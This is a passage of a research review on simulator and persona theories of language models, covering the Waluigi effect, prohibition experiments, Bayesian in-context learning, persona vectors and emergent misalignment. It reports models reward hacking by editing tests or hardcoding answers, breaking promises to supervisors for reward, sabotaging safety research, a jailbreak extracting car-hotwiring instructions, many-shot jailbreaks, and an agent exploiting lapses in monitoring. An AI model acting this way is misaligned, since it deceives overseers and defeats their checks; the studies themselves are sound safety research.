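Nardo cited experiments by Perez and colleagues in which more RLHF made models more likely to express worrying preferences, such as not wanting to be shut down. One objection is that the models mostly had to answer a single yes or no, so the experiments don't test what happens in long conversations. The models also became more agreeable and less Machiavellian with RLHF, whereas a Waluigi effect should have had the opposite effect.

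One exchange in the comments suggests that the conjecture is hard to test. Nardo had written a prompt in which rebels free a prisoner called Chad McCool from OpenAI's rules. A commenter used it to get ChatGPT to explain how to hotwire a car, but the chatbot refused the next forbidden request as usual. Asked about a similar case, Nardo wondered whether the refusal came from a deceptive Chad rather than a good one. If a refusal can be read as deception, no transcript could count against the conjecture.

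### Do prohibitions raise the conduct they name?

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested whether a ban backfires, using the simplest kind, an order not to use a certain word. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, produced 40,000 samples in response to 2,500 questions that each had one natural single-word answer. It broke the ban in 5% of samples when it would have been unlikely to use the word without the ban, and in 44% when it would have been very likely to.

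In Rana's data, banning a word lowered its probability by about 56 percentage points on average when that probability was originally at least 80%. When it was originally below 20%, the average hardly changed. The ban slightly lowered the probability in 942 of these prompts, but raised it enough in the other 62 to roughly cancel out the decreases. This agrees with the earlier point about pink elephants, that a rule helps least when the conduct was already unlikely.

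Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report a stronger backfire in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. They gave nine open models 5,000 prompts that said not to mention something, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The forbidden word was more probable soon after the ban than much later, especially when the text in between was on the same topic. One of the largest models, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or none of this effect. The main measure has a weakness, however, because it compares two points after the ban. Words that have just appeared tend to recur, so an instruction to mention the word might produce a similar pattern.

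These are effects on words, and a model can repeat a forbidden word without playing a rebellious character. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) examined a chatbot companion whose instructions forbade poetic language and listed particular words to avoid. Per character of text, the listed words were 9 to 15 times rarer in its replies than in its descriptions of itself, where the ban didn't apply. But some of the poetic manner survived. For example, words related to sound appeared in 18.2% of the messages that the companion initiated and 3.5% of those from its users. The two kinds of text differ in other ways too, but the ban seems to have suppressed the listed words and only partly changed the character.

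The experiments closest to agents' actual work measure cheating. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models programming problems with faulty automated tests and counted how often they cheated by hardcoding answers or editing the test files, in 360 runs per condition. The models cheated in 23.6% of runs with no rule, 16.9% with a one-sentence ban, and 9.7% with a policy document that named the forbidden acts. If naming misconduct made it more likely, the policy should not have worked better than the one-sentence ban.

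Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception. It cheated in 31.1% of its 45 runs with the policy, more often than without it. Its rate also rose above the baseline, to 28.9%, when Gomez gave it a tool for reporting faults and no policy, so a rebellious reaction to the ban is not the obvious explanation. With both the policy and the tool, its rate fell below the baseline, and the rate across all eight models was 5.3%.

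Roth and colleagues also varied the rules in their games. Five models played three games, with instructions that only explained the game, told them to follow the rules, or explicitly forbade hacking. Every model cheated less with each stricter instruction, but cheating didn't disappear. The researchers also tried a stock plot about AI, telling the models that their existence depended on winning and that they would be replaced if they failed. This made little difference overall, though the Claude and Gemini models cheated less.

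In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, judges classified 57.1% of solutions as cheating. A rule about valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, cheated 8.3 points more with the rule. So bans can fail, and may make a particular model cheat more, but they reduced cheating on average in all three experiments on it. A developer who wants agents to leave the test files alone should tell them so, but long lists of things the agent was unlikely to do anyway are harder to justify.

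These experiments don't quite test the Waluigi effect as Nardo defined it, because they count how often a model breaks a rule when nobody urges it to, while Nardo's definition concerns how easily someone can push it to break one. An experimenter could give one agent a rule and another agent no rule, show both the same message from a would-be rebel, and compare how often each joins the rebel. Adding a third agent, whose instructions mention the misconduct without forbidding it, would separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the mention.

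## Do language models update on context as this account says?

If a model infers a character by the odds rule, its behaviour should change along a predictable curve as evidence accumulates. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) measured such curves for five personas that post-training normally suppresses. They found that an equation with four adjustable numbers fits the curves closely.

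### Up to 128 answers from a narcissist

The questions came from a collection by Perez and colleagues. Each is a yes-or-no question about whether the model would say a particular statement, such as that it would do whatever it takes to get what it wants. Three sets of 1,000 questions cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The persona's answer is yes to half the questions in each set and no to the rest, so a model can't imitate the persona by always giving the same answer.

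The context was a chat in which a user had asked up to 128 of these questions and the Assistant had always answered as the persona would. The user then asked a new question, and Bigelow and colleagues recorded the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No". They tried 25 different numbers of examples, with 100 random sets of examples for each number. Their main model was the small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As examples accumulated, the probability of the persona's answer rose slowly, then quickly, and levelled off near 100%.

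Bigelow and colleagues also changed the model's internal state directly, using a technique called activation steering. At each layer, a network represents a token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts that ended in the persona's answer, did the same for prompts that ended in the opposite answer, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to the activations while the model runs makes the persona's answers more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely.

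The equation predicts the log odds of the persona after N examples, with steering of strength m:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the log of the prior odds, before any examples. The middle term is the evidence, where γ sets its overall size and α sets how quickly the value of further examples falls. The last term is the effect of steering.

If α were 0, every example would add the same amount of evidence, as each passage did in the employee example. Bigelow and colleagues derive this constant rate for an ideal Bayesian learner, but they set the power below one because earlier studies of long prompts had found diminishing returns. This feature of the equation therefore comes from observations of models, not from Bayes' rule.

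The numbers below are illustrative. The persona starts with a probability of 1%, so b is −4.6, and γ is 1. In the middle column, α is 0.5, so the evidence equals the square root of N. The last column adds steering that raises the log odds by 1.6.

| Examples | Persona's probability if each example counts equally | With diminishing returns | With diminishing returns and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
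| 0 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 12% |
| 4 | 35% | 7% | 27% |
| 9 | 99% | 17% | 50% |
| 16 | over 99% | 35% | 73% |
| 25 | over 99% | 60% | 88% |
| 64 | over 99% | 97% | 99% |

With diminishing returns, the first example multiplies the odds by 2.7 and the 25th by only about 1.1. Doubling the total evidence takes four times as many examples.

The curve is S-shaped because, as in the employee example, equal steps in log odds change the probability little near 0% or 100% and a lot near 50%. The model can therefore appear to switch abruptly from one character to another even though the log odds have been rising smoothly. The documents that visibly change an agent's behaviour could be weaker evidence than the ones before them.

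The equation also implies that the effects of steering and examples add in log odds. In the table, steering alone raises the persona's probability by only four percentage points, but it reduces the number of examples needed to reach 50% from about 21 to 9. Bigelow and colleagues predicted these crossover points from the equation, and their predictions correlated at 0.97 with the observed values.

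Over the full range of example counts and steering strengths, predicted and observed probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 on data not used to fit the equation. The correlation was 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B, two models of similar size, and 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B. Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personas after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more.

### What a correlation of 0.98 leaves open

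For each model and persona, Bigelow and colleagues left out the data for a few neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the equation to the rest, and predicted the missing data. This is a fair test of whether steering and examples combine according to the equation. It doesn't test whether the equation can predict a new persona, because they fitted its four numbers afresh for each one. It doesn't test predictions for longer contexts either, because every fit included data from all 25 example counts.

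The paper also fitted its equation to averages over 100 selections of examples, and reports that the equation describes averages better than individual contexts. That is a serious limit for agents, because an agent works from one particular set of documents, and the average doesn't show how much its behavior depends on which documents it reads.

The equation also works when there is no character to infer. When the model had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences from financial news, the correlation was 0.96. So the curve probably describes how these models learn from examples in general. Inferring a narcissist would be one case, and learning a rule such as "agree with boastful statements" would be another. As with the log of misfiled heater returns, only a different kind of task could distinguish these two explanations, and Bigelow and colleagues measured only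 yes-or-no answers.

The examples were also the Assistant's own earlier answers, the kind of text that should influence the model most on the simulator account. If the same answers appeared in a stranger's questionnaire, it should take many more of them to have the same effect, and they might have none.

Diminishing returns fit simulator theory quite well, even though the theory did not predict them. After twenty answers from a narcissist, a reader has a good idea of what the twenty-first will be, so it adds little. But a model that makes poor use of distant text would produce a similar curve. The possibility that someone staged the examples would limit the total evidence they could provide, whereas evidence that grows as a power of N has no limit. The personas reach nearly 100% so early that these data can't easily show which is right.

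Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior because it adds a constant to the log odds whatever the examples are. A fixed amount of extra evidence would also add a constant, so the fit can't establish that steering changes an actual prior inside the model. Also, if steering only raised the prior, very strong steering should make the persona certain, but beyond some strength the answers moved back towards 50%. The researchers take this as a sign that the model represents the persona in this simple way only within a limited range.

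### A direction for each trait

The persona vectors of Chen and colleagues (2025), mentioned earlier, come from a similar subtraction. The method starts with two sets of system prompts, which are the developer's instructions at the top of the context. One set encourages the trait and the other discourages it. The model answers questions under both, and another model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait. The persona vector v is then a difference between two averages:

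v = (mean activation over answers that show the trait) − (mean activation over answers that do not)

Researchers can use v to measure how far a model has moved towards the trait, or add v to the activations to push the model towards it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used the same procedure for 240 traits, including "speculative" and "acerbic", with 2,400 answers on each side for every trait.

According to *Where is the Mind?*, the vectors predicted how training on a narrow task would change a model's personality, and subtracting the relevant vector suppressed the change. System prompts and examples in the context move a model along the same directions as training, so Marks and colleagues argue that we can regard training as a form of conditioning. The "evil" direction also breaks down into parts for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, and these parts are active when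 the model processes ordinary training text about those subjects.

This is better evidence for characters than a curve of yes-or-no answers, because a persona vector changes behaviour on many different questions. But it doesn't show that the model weighs evidence by Bayes' rule. A context could move the model too far along the "evil" direction, or move it for the wrong reason, and the vector would still record the movement. Results from system prompts and demonstrations also don't show how far a memo by somebody else would move the model.

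Some traits are also much harder to move than others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied the method to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Steering had its largest effects on traits the models normally showed little of, such as exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy. All nine traits connected with agents' work, including being ethical and being goal-oriented, were already strong without steering, and steering the models further towards them changed little.

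This might suggest that an agent's aims are more stable than its manner, but Zeng and colleagues only steered towards each trait, and a trait that already scores 90 out of 100 has little room to rise. They didn't test whether ethical conduct can fall, which is what matters for an agent reading corrupt memos.

Failing to find a vector for a character doesn't prove that the character is absent. The model gpt-oss-20b refused to write any examples for the trait "evil", so Zeng and colleagues could not compute a vector from its answers. They took one from a further-trained version of the model, added it to the original model, and recovered the behaviour. The remaining refusals appeared in the model's written reasoning. Post-training seems to have made the character hard to elicit, but not to have removed it.

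### Do the models obey Bayes' rule?

The studies so far assume that learning from context is roughly Bayesian and measure how well that assumption fits. Falck and colleagues tested the assumption itself in 2024. They describe a drug trial in which a model is given the results of 50 patients. It could predict patient 51's result immediately, or first generate results for more patients. The generated results add no new information, so a Bayesian model's two predictions should agree when the second is averaged over many sets of generated results. This is the martingale property from the earlier calculations about polite and rude turns.

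Researchers gave models between 50 and 100 observations, had them generate more, and compared the results with an exact Bayesian calculation. The data were simulated coin flips, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and short records of symptoms and diseases, and the models ranged from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4. With 50 coin flips in the context, most models passed this comparison when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 often did not. Failures became frequent when they generated 100 more. Most models also failed on the bell-curve numbers, and both models tested on the medical records failed.

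Falck and colleagues point out that small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of departing from the correct calculation at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. This is a problem for applying simulator theory to agents, which may take hundreds of steps and read their own output at each one.

The tests apply to data whose order doesn't matter, and a model can fail them if its predictions change when the same examples are reordered. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that such failures rule out exact Bayesian inference, but consider it more useful to ask how much worse they make the predictions. They measured this as loss in bits, where predicting a fair coin flip has a loss of one bit. After 256 examples, Qwen2.5-7B's loss was 0.020 bits higher than that of exact Bayesian predictions for data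 with two possible outcomes, and 0.039 bits higher with four. For the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the differences were 0.011 and 0.022 bits. These figures were calculated after slightly adjusting the models' predictions by spreading 1% of the probability evenly over the outcomes.

The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to those of a simple counter, which sets each outcome's probability to its frequency so far. The difference was largest when there were few examples, because a counter gives a probability of zero to any outcome that hasn't yet occurred. So the models seem to have something like a prior. Their excess loss was larger on harder tasks. When Qwen2.5-7B had to continue pairs of numbers related by a noisy straight line, the excess was 0.388 bits after 25 pairs and 0.131 after 100.

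An error of 0.02 bits hardly matters for one prediction or a short document. But if it stayed at that level for 100 predictions, it would add up to two bits, a likelihood ratio of 4. Over a long task, it could therefore favour the wrong character about as strongly as one of the passages in the employee example favoured the concealer.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions instead of artificial data. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question many times, with its earlier answers kept in the context. On average, its answer probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the shift disappeared when the context already included five answers that the model had given in separate conversations. A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

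This seems to contradict Falck and colleagues, who found more trouble in longer runs. But their models began with at least 50 observations, while Kim and colleagues' model began with only a question, so its first few answers may have shown it what kind of sequence it was writing. If the same thing happens with characters, the first few turns of an agent's work could influence its character more than they would under an exact calculation, though neither experiment tested this.

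The direction of the errors also matters. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes checking whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change, which it should not do for an exact Bayesian. A model has entrenched beliefs if it tends to move further in the direction it already leans. In an agent, this tendency could turn a slight suspicion that the character is a concealer into a settled belief without any new documents, a steady drift that the exact calculation rules out.

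None of these tests gives a simple yes or no answer, because each compares a model with a particular Bayesian calculation, and the model's predictions may reflect different assumptions about the data. *Position* (2026), which argues that systems directing AI agents should follow Bayes' rule, warns that the results can also depend on how researchers word the prompt.

### Writing the calculation out

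Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which greatly changes the results. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They told each model the prior probability of every class and how likely each experimental result was, so there was a correct answer. After each experiment, the model had to state its new probabilities.

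None of the five open models updated accurately without written reasoning. By the end, they gave the correct class at least 30 percentage points less probability than exact Bayesian updating would. The newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability.

With reasoning turned on, the three newer models came close to the exact answer, and Gemma-4-31B matched the Bayesian benchmark throughout. When Filbry and colleagues made the probabilities too complicated to work out by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the method it needed but made up the results. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the benchmark.

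These results show that models can apply Bayes' rule to a problem someone has set out for them. Simulator theory requires the network to do something similar unprompted, while predicting ordinary text, and about a character nobody has defined. A model could be good at either task and bad at the other. Written reasoning might protect an agent from a misleading document, if the agent notes that a corrupt manager's memo is no evidence about the agent's own aims. The reasoning might also strengthen the document's influence, because what the agent writes becomes part of the context, in the Assistant's own voice.

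Filbry and colleagues also asked models for the probabilities of related future events. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in only 10% of cases. These results fit the picture of a model that doesn't settle on its beliefs in advance, like the agent playing twenty questions, but stays consistent with what it has already written.

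### Looking for the belief inside

The probabilities a language model states may differ from those it uses internally. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov models, the simple random processes that Xie and colleagues used in their theory. At each point in a sequence, every hidden state has a correct probability. A linear readout of the language models' activations accounted for 83% to 99% of the variation in these probabilities at the best layer.

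The networks also appear to use this information. When Balcells and colleagues altered the part of the activations they had identified, in ways that should preserve the correct belief, the predictions stayed about as good as before. Control alterations made them much worse. These were ordinary language models that had not been trained on the sequences, unlike the small transformers trained on dice and coins. This is strong evidence that something close to Bayesian inference can happen inside a language model, but the hidden states were those of a random process, which has no aims.

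Two studies come closer to testing characters and documents. In one, Yan and colleagues tested three personas in a setting taken from Bigelow and colleagues. This study includes characters, but its first-person statements are still written in the persona's own voice.

The other study, *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), used text by and about other people. The researchers stopped a model after each sentence of a story and asked it to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was from 0 to 10. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole and rose again when he rescued some frightened creatures trapped there. The researchers could predict these ratings from the model's activations as it processed the story without the question. Changing the activations also changed the ratings.

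So a model keeps a running estimate of a story's mood, even if nobody asks for one. The researchers add that the Bayesian calculation is hard to apply directly to free text because the amount of evidence varies so much between passages. They did not study whether a sad story made the Assistant sadder, or a story about a rebellious machine made it more rebellious. A reader can understand a villain's aims without adopting them, and a model might do the same.

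## How firmly does assistant training fix the character?

janus developed simulator theory by experimenting with base models, but companies build agents from models that have had post-training. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training changes how probable each character is but not how the model works. In their persona selection model, pre-training teaches the network a distribution over characters, and each post-training example makes the characters who would have responded that way more probable. The result is still a distribution, now over versions of the Assistant, and the context can shift it further.

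Under the persona selection model, post-training can still teach new skills. For example, nobody in the pre-training text uses Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the language model has to learn it in post-training. Marks and colleagues would say the language model learns that the Assistant is someone who knows the format.

### Weak evidence against a strong prior

Suppose post-training has cut the odds on an Assistant who will help with anything, however harmful, to 1 to 1,000,000 (the numbers here are invented). A passage with a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of that character raises the odds to 5 to 1,000,000, which is still too small to notice. It would take nine independent passages of this strength to make that character more likely than not. If there is a 1% chance that somebody staged all the passages, as in the earlier example of the five memos, their combined ratio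 can't exceed 100, so the character's probability can't rise above about 0.01%.

Attackers have overcome such odds with many-shot jailbreaks, prompts full of examples in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues describe these as overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with everything. Each example can be weak evidence. If each is only 1.15 times more likely under the compliant character, a hundred independent examples multiply the odds of that character by more than a million.

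But post-training can't separate characters who act alike during training, as with the well-behaved pretenders in the Waluigi debate. If the training consists of chats about recipes and homework, the faithful employee and the concealer from the earlier example would write the same replies. The odds would stay at 49 to 1 in favor of the faithful employee, and three passages that each favor the concealer by a ratio of 5 would still make the concealer more likely.

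Training a model to be honest about homework could also make it more honest about defects. But Minder and colleagues warn that if post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, the Assistant inherits whatever values those fragments contain, including some that nobody intended.

### From consultants to ghosts

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues compared the Assistant with other characters inside three open models. Each model answered questions in 275 roles, and the researchers averaged its activations for each role. These averages varied most along a line from roles like the Assistant, such as evaluator and consultant, to fantastical ones, such as ghost and bard. The default Assistant was almost at the first end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average over the other roles.

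Moving a model along this axis changes who it claims to be. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen. When it was steered away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With further steering, it said it was C-17, a coder who prays to "the god of the code".

Much of the axis exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues took it from two post-trained models, used it to steer the corresponding base models, and gave those models openings to finish, such as "My job is to". With this steering, the base models wrote more often about being therapists or consultants and less often about a religious purpose. So post-training seems to have built the Assistant largely out of helpful characters the model could already play, as the persona selection model predicts.

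The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away when the user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant.

When the models drifted, they seem mostly to have responded to the latest message rather than adding up evidence across the conversation. The content of a user's message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. If the models were keeping a simple running total of evidence, a message's content should have predicted the movement better. However, messages within a conversation resemble one another, so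 the latest also carries information about earlier ones. A poem or a consoling reply might also lie far from the Assistant's usual activations whichever character the model is playing.

The experiment used conversations, so the same pattern may not hold for documents. It would be reassuring if it did, because an agent that moved away from the Assistant while discussing a disturbing diary might return when somebody asked it to fix a spreadsheet.

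Distance from the Assistant is also an imperfect measure of bad aims. Lu and colleagues had Qwen 3 32B play a role in one turn and sent it a harmful request in the next. The model complied more often when it was further from the Assistant, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, and the model complied more often as the demon. A manager who suppresses safety complaints may sound much like a consultant, so the change that a corrupt memo would cause might hardly show up on the axis.

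The researchers kept the models closer to the Assistant by setting a minimum for their position on the axis. At the best settings, this reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of general ability. Post-training alone had therefore left the character less stable than it could be.

### What survives from pre-training

Other characters also remain available after post-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed four traits, including evil and sycophancy, through the training of the open model OLMo-3-7B. They could extract persona vectors after 0.22% of pre-training, and vectors from early stages still steered the finished assistant. Post-training reduced the expression of the evil and sycophantic traits mainly at the stage where the model learned from pairs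 of better and worse replies. They conclude that post-training adjusts the strength of these traits rather than creating them from scratch. Their experiment shows that an engineer can bring a trait back by changing the model's activations, but it doesn't show that a document could do the same.

In the experiment described earlier, Tice and colleagues changed the pre-training text. Both models then received the same post-training and a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action in 34% of test scenarios, while the model pre-trained on extra documents about well-behaved AIs chose it in 9%. The extra documents made up about 1% of the training text, and adding them only near the end of pre-training gave most of the benefit.

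Stories about bad AIs had a much weaker effect. Before post-training, they raised the misalignment score from 45% to 51% on questions for which the researchers had written matching documents, but the score stayed at 40% on other questions. After post-training, the model that had read more about bad AIs behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. This result counts against a simple rule that more stories about bad AIs in the training data produce a worse-behaved Assistant.

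Post-training even made the model pretrained on good examples slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their safety examples, which mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, and the test, which was about deception and seeking power. This fits the earlier point that training fixes the character most firmly in the situations it covers. But the models were small, each scenario offered only two choices, and the post-training did not include reinforcement learning.

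### From insecure code to world domination

If post-training selects a character, further training on a narrow task might select a different one. In the standard example, Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code became malicious, an effect researchers now call emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues report a similar result at Anthropic, where a Claude model trained to cheat on coding tasks later sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination.

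In one of Betley and colleagues' training examples, a user building a medical app asks for help with a template, and the reply adds a function whose documentation warns against using it on untrusted data. Someone who adds such a function without comment may be malicious. As described earlier, the broad malice does not appear if the user in the training examples asks for the flaws. Adding such a request to the training prompt is called inoculation prompting, and it also worked when Anthropic researchers asked Claude to cheat.

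A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues objected that the theory could also have explained the opposite result. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, the commenter argued, so the theory would also have seemed confirmed if the model had stayed harmless. One of the researchers replied that the examples look too strange to be ordinary carelessness, and that the prediction is about an increase in malice, not how common malice is among bad programmers.

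Both have a point, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that careless characters initially outnumber malicious ones by 300 to 1, and that a careless programmer leaves a security hole in 30% of replies and a malicious one in 90%. One insecure reply raises the odds of malice from 1:300 to 1:100, so carelessness is still far more likely. But in the experiment every reply had a hole, and after ten independent examples the odds would be about 197:1 in favour of malice.

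This calculation predicts more malicious behaviour than the models show. In the same exchange, the researcher says that broadly malicious behaviour is quite rare in these models, though more common than before. Perhaps training updates the model less than exact Bayesian inference would, or the model mostly learns a character who always writes bad code but is otherwise harmless. Either way, the persona selection model predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

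Two further results are better explained by characters than by a loose association between bad code and bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues found a feature inside GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Betley and colleagues trained a model to respond like the good Terminator from the second film. When the context gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model behaved like that film's evil Terminator, a character that training had not rewarded.

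Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, challenge the idea that such models have acquired a generally evil persona. Using the models' activations from before the harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the average training example. After the training, the models gave the most harmful answers to the questions closest to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Li and colleagues also rewrote medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. This reduced the models' misalignment by about half on average.

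They compared the trained models with models that had only been told to be evil. For the prompted models, the correlation was close to zero on average (−0.08), but it varied widely across four models, from −0.66 to +0.69. The distances also appear to be measured from the insecure code, which the prompted models had never seen, and nothing in the persona account implies that their behaviour should depend on it.

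Still, a model that had become generally evil should not be so much worse on questions resembling its training data. Marks and colleagues can reply that the Assistant needn't be the same in every context, and that a question similar to the training data makes the malicious version more likely. That reply is consistent with Li and colleagues' results, but it makes the persona account nearly the same as the claim that models generalise to similar inputs. For an agent, the difference is whether a memo about hidden complaints would affect only similar paperwork or also an expense claim.

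### Changes that no character explains

Some text changes an assistant's behaviour without being plausible evidence about any character. Character inference can explain why a model keeps complying after it has written "Sure, here's", but not why a meaningless string made it write those words. Marks and colleagues doubt that the string is evidence of a more compliant Assistant. They suggest that the string exploits a fault in the network and makes the network play the Assistant badly, as a drunk author might write a character badly.

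That puts the first step of the attack outside the theory. It also makes the theory harder to test, because any result that doesn't fit could be explained as another fault. One way to check would be to reword the document, since a fault might depend on the exact tokens but evidence about a character should mostly survive rewording.

Li and colleagues trained models on harmful data, then added random tokens to the ends of eight questions. The harmfulness scores of the answers to a question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. A few meaningless tokens should not provide that much evidence about the speaker. These models may be unusually unstable, because the training had set the Assistant's usual behaviour against a new one. Even so, an experimenter who sees an agent's behaviour change after it reads a memo should try several versions of the memo.

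Post-training has affected more than the Assistant's own lines. In the coin experiment described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually had the user's coin land in favour of its preferred task. If post-training had changed only the Assistant's character, the coin should have remained fair. Claude also refuses to continue a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, even when the text isn't formatted as a chat.

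### Shoggoth, router or operating system?

Marks and colleagues describe several views of what else might shape the model's behavior. On the operating-system view, the model runs a simulation, the Assistant is a character in it, and all goals belong to the characters. Post-training may add simple mechanisms, such as a filter for sexual content, but no new goals. The loaded coin would then result from the Assistant's preferences carrying over into other text. If this view is right, the heater memo works as simulator theory describes, and developers can predict its effect by asking what it implies about the Assistant.

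The router view adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to keep users engaged, which has several personalities and switches between them when it estimates that the user is likely to get bored. The system as a whole promotes engagement, although none of its characters wants it. A model trained to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics could similarly switch from Alice, a character whose knowledge extends to 2025, to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who could truthfully say he didn't know who won.

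With a router, a document's effect would depend on which switches between characters training had rewarded, as well as on what the document implies about the speaker. A line about failing tests might bring out a character who cheats, even if a manager's confession of fraud has no effect. Developers who examined each character separately would miss this. But Marks and colleagues expect a simple router's goal to be closely related to its training, and they think the router might stop working properly in unfamiliar situations.

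On the shoggoth view, named after an alien creature in horror fiction, the network itself has goals, possibly inhuman ones, and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. The heater memo would not change these goals, but the agent could learn from it who checks the records and what it could get away with. The agent might read a hundred corrupt memos without changing its behaviour, then act on a note that monitoring will be off for the weekend. A dishonest human character would also notice that note, so this behaviour alone wouldn't prove the shoggoth view.

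Current evidence doesn't settle which view is right, though it makes a strong shoggoth unlikely in the models tested. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued them as part of a programming file. If the network had goals of its own, we would expect to see signs of them outside the chat, but Marks and colleagues usually see none. The coin example is one of the exceptions, but all three views can explain it. One of the researchers, replying to a comment, describes the views as points on a spectrum.

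### What large-scale reinforcement learning could change

Reinforcement learning alone can train a network that starts from random parameters to play Go better than any human, so it can create goal-directed behaviour without human characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues expect language models mostly to reuse the characters they already have, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. But they expect much larger amounts of reinforcement learning to give other kinds of agency more opportunity to develop. In February 2026, they wrote that their theory had not become a noticeably worse guide as post-training grew during 2025.

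A newer and less reassuring study by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. The copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

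Continued training made the models' honesty depend more on what they expected to earn a reward. A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

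Højmark and colleagues also give a few hand-picked examples in which documents in the context had this kind of effect. In one, a model found a hidden grading script in its working folder and added an unrelated piece of code because the script checked for it. The script influenced the model by revealing what would score well, and the model didn't need to infer anything about the Assistant's character. If deployed agents come to work this way, a stray test file could influence their behavior more than a memo from a corrupt manager.

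A student who cares only about marks would behave the same way, so reward-seeking could itself be part of a character. If so, it should come with other traits of such a student, perhaps flattering examiners or resenting surprise tests. The experiment didn't test for these. The models also hadn't received the safety training that released models get, so the figures don't apply to the o3 that people used.

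Reinforcement learning may also make models less responsive to the characters a prompt suggests. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh et al., 2026) studied training in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. It compared Qwen3-32B, which had this training, with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which did not. When both were asked to solve maths problems as a kindergartener, a judge model found Llama more childlike in 50% of comparisons and Qwen more childlike in 33%. These models differ in many other ways, but Oh and colleagues also trained copies of a single model. The reward training lowered its score for staying in character consistently from 3.19 to 3.06, while adding varied personas to the training raised the score to 3.41.

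They also derive a formula for how such rewards should change the probability of a style of reasoning. We can apply it to characters and write it in odds:

odds after training = odds before × (1 + kμ₁) / (1 + kμ₂)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the chances that each character solves the problem, and k is larger when training gives more weight to the reward. This looks like the odds rule, but with each character's chance of success in place of the likelihood of the text. The reward depends on whether the character gets the right answer, however unlikely it is that anyone in the pre-training text would have written the reply.

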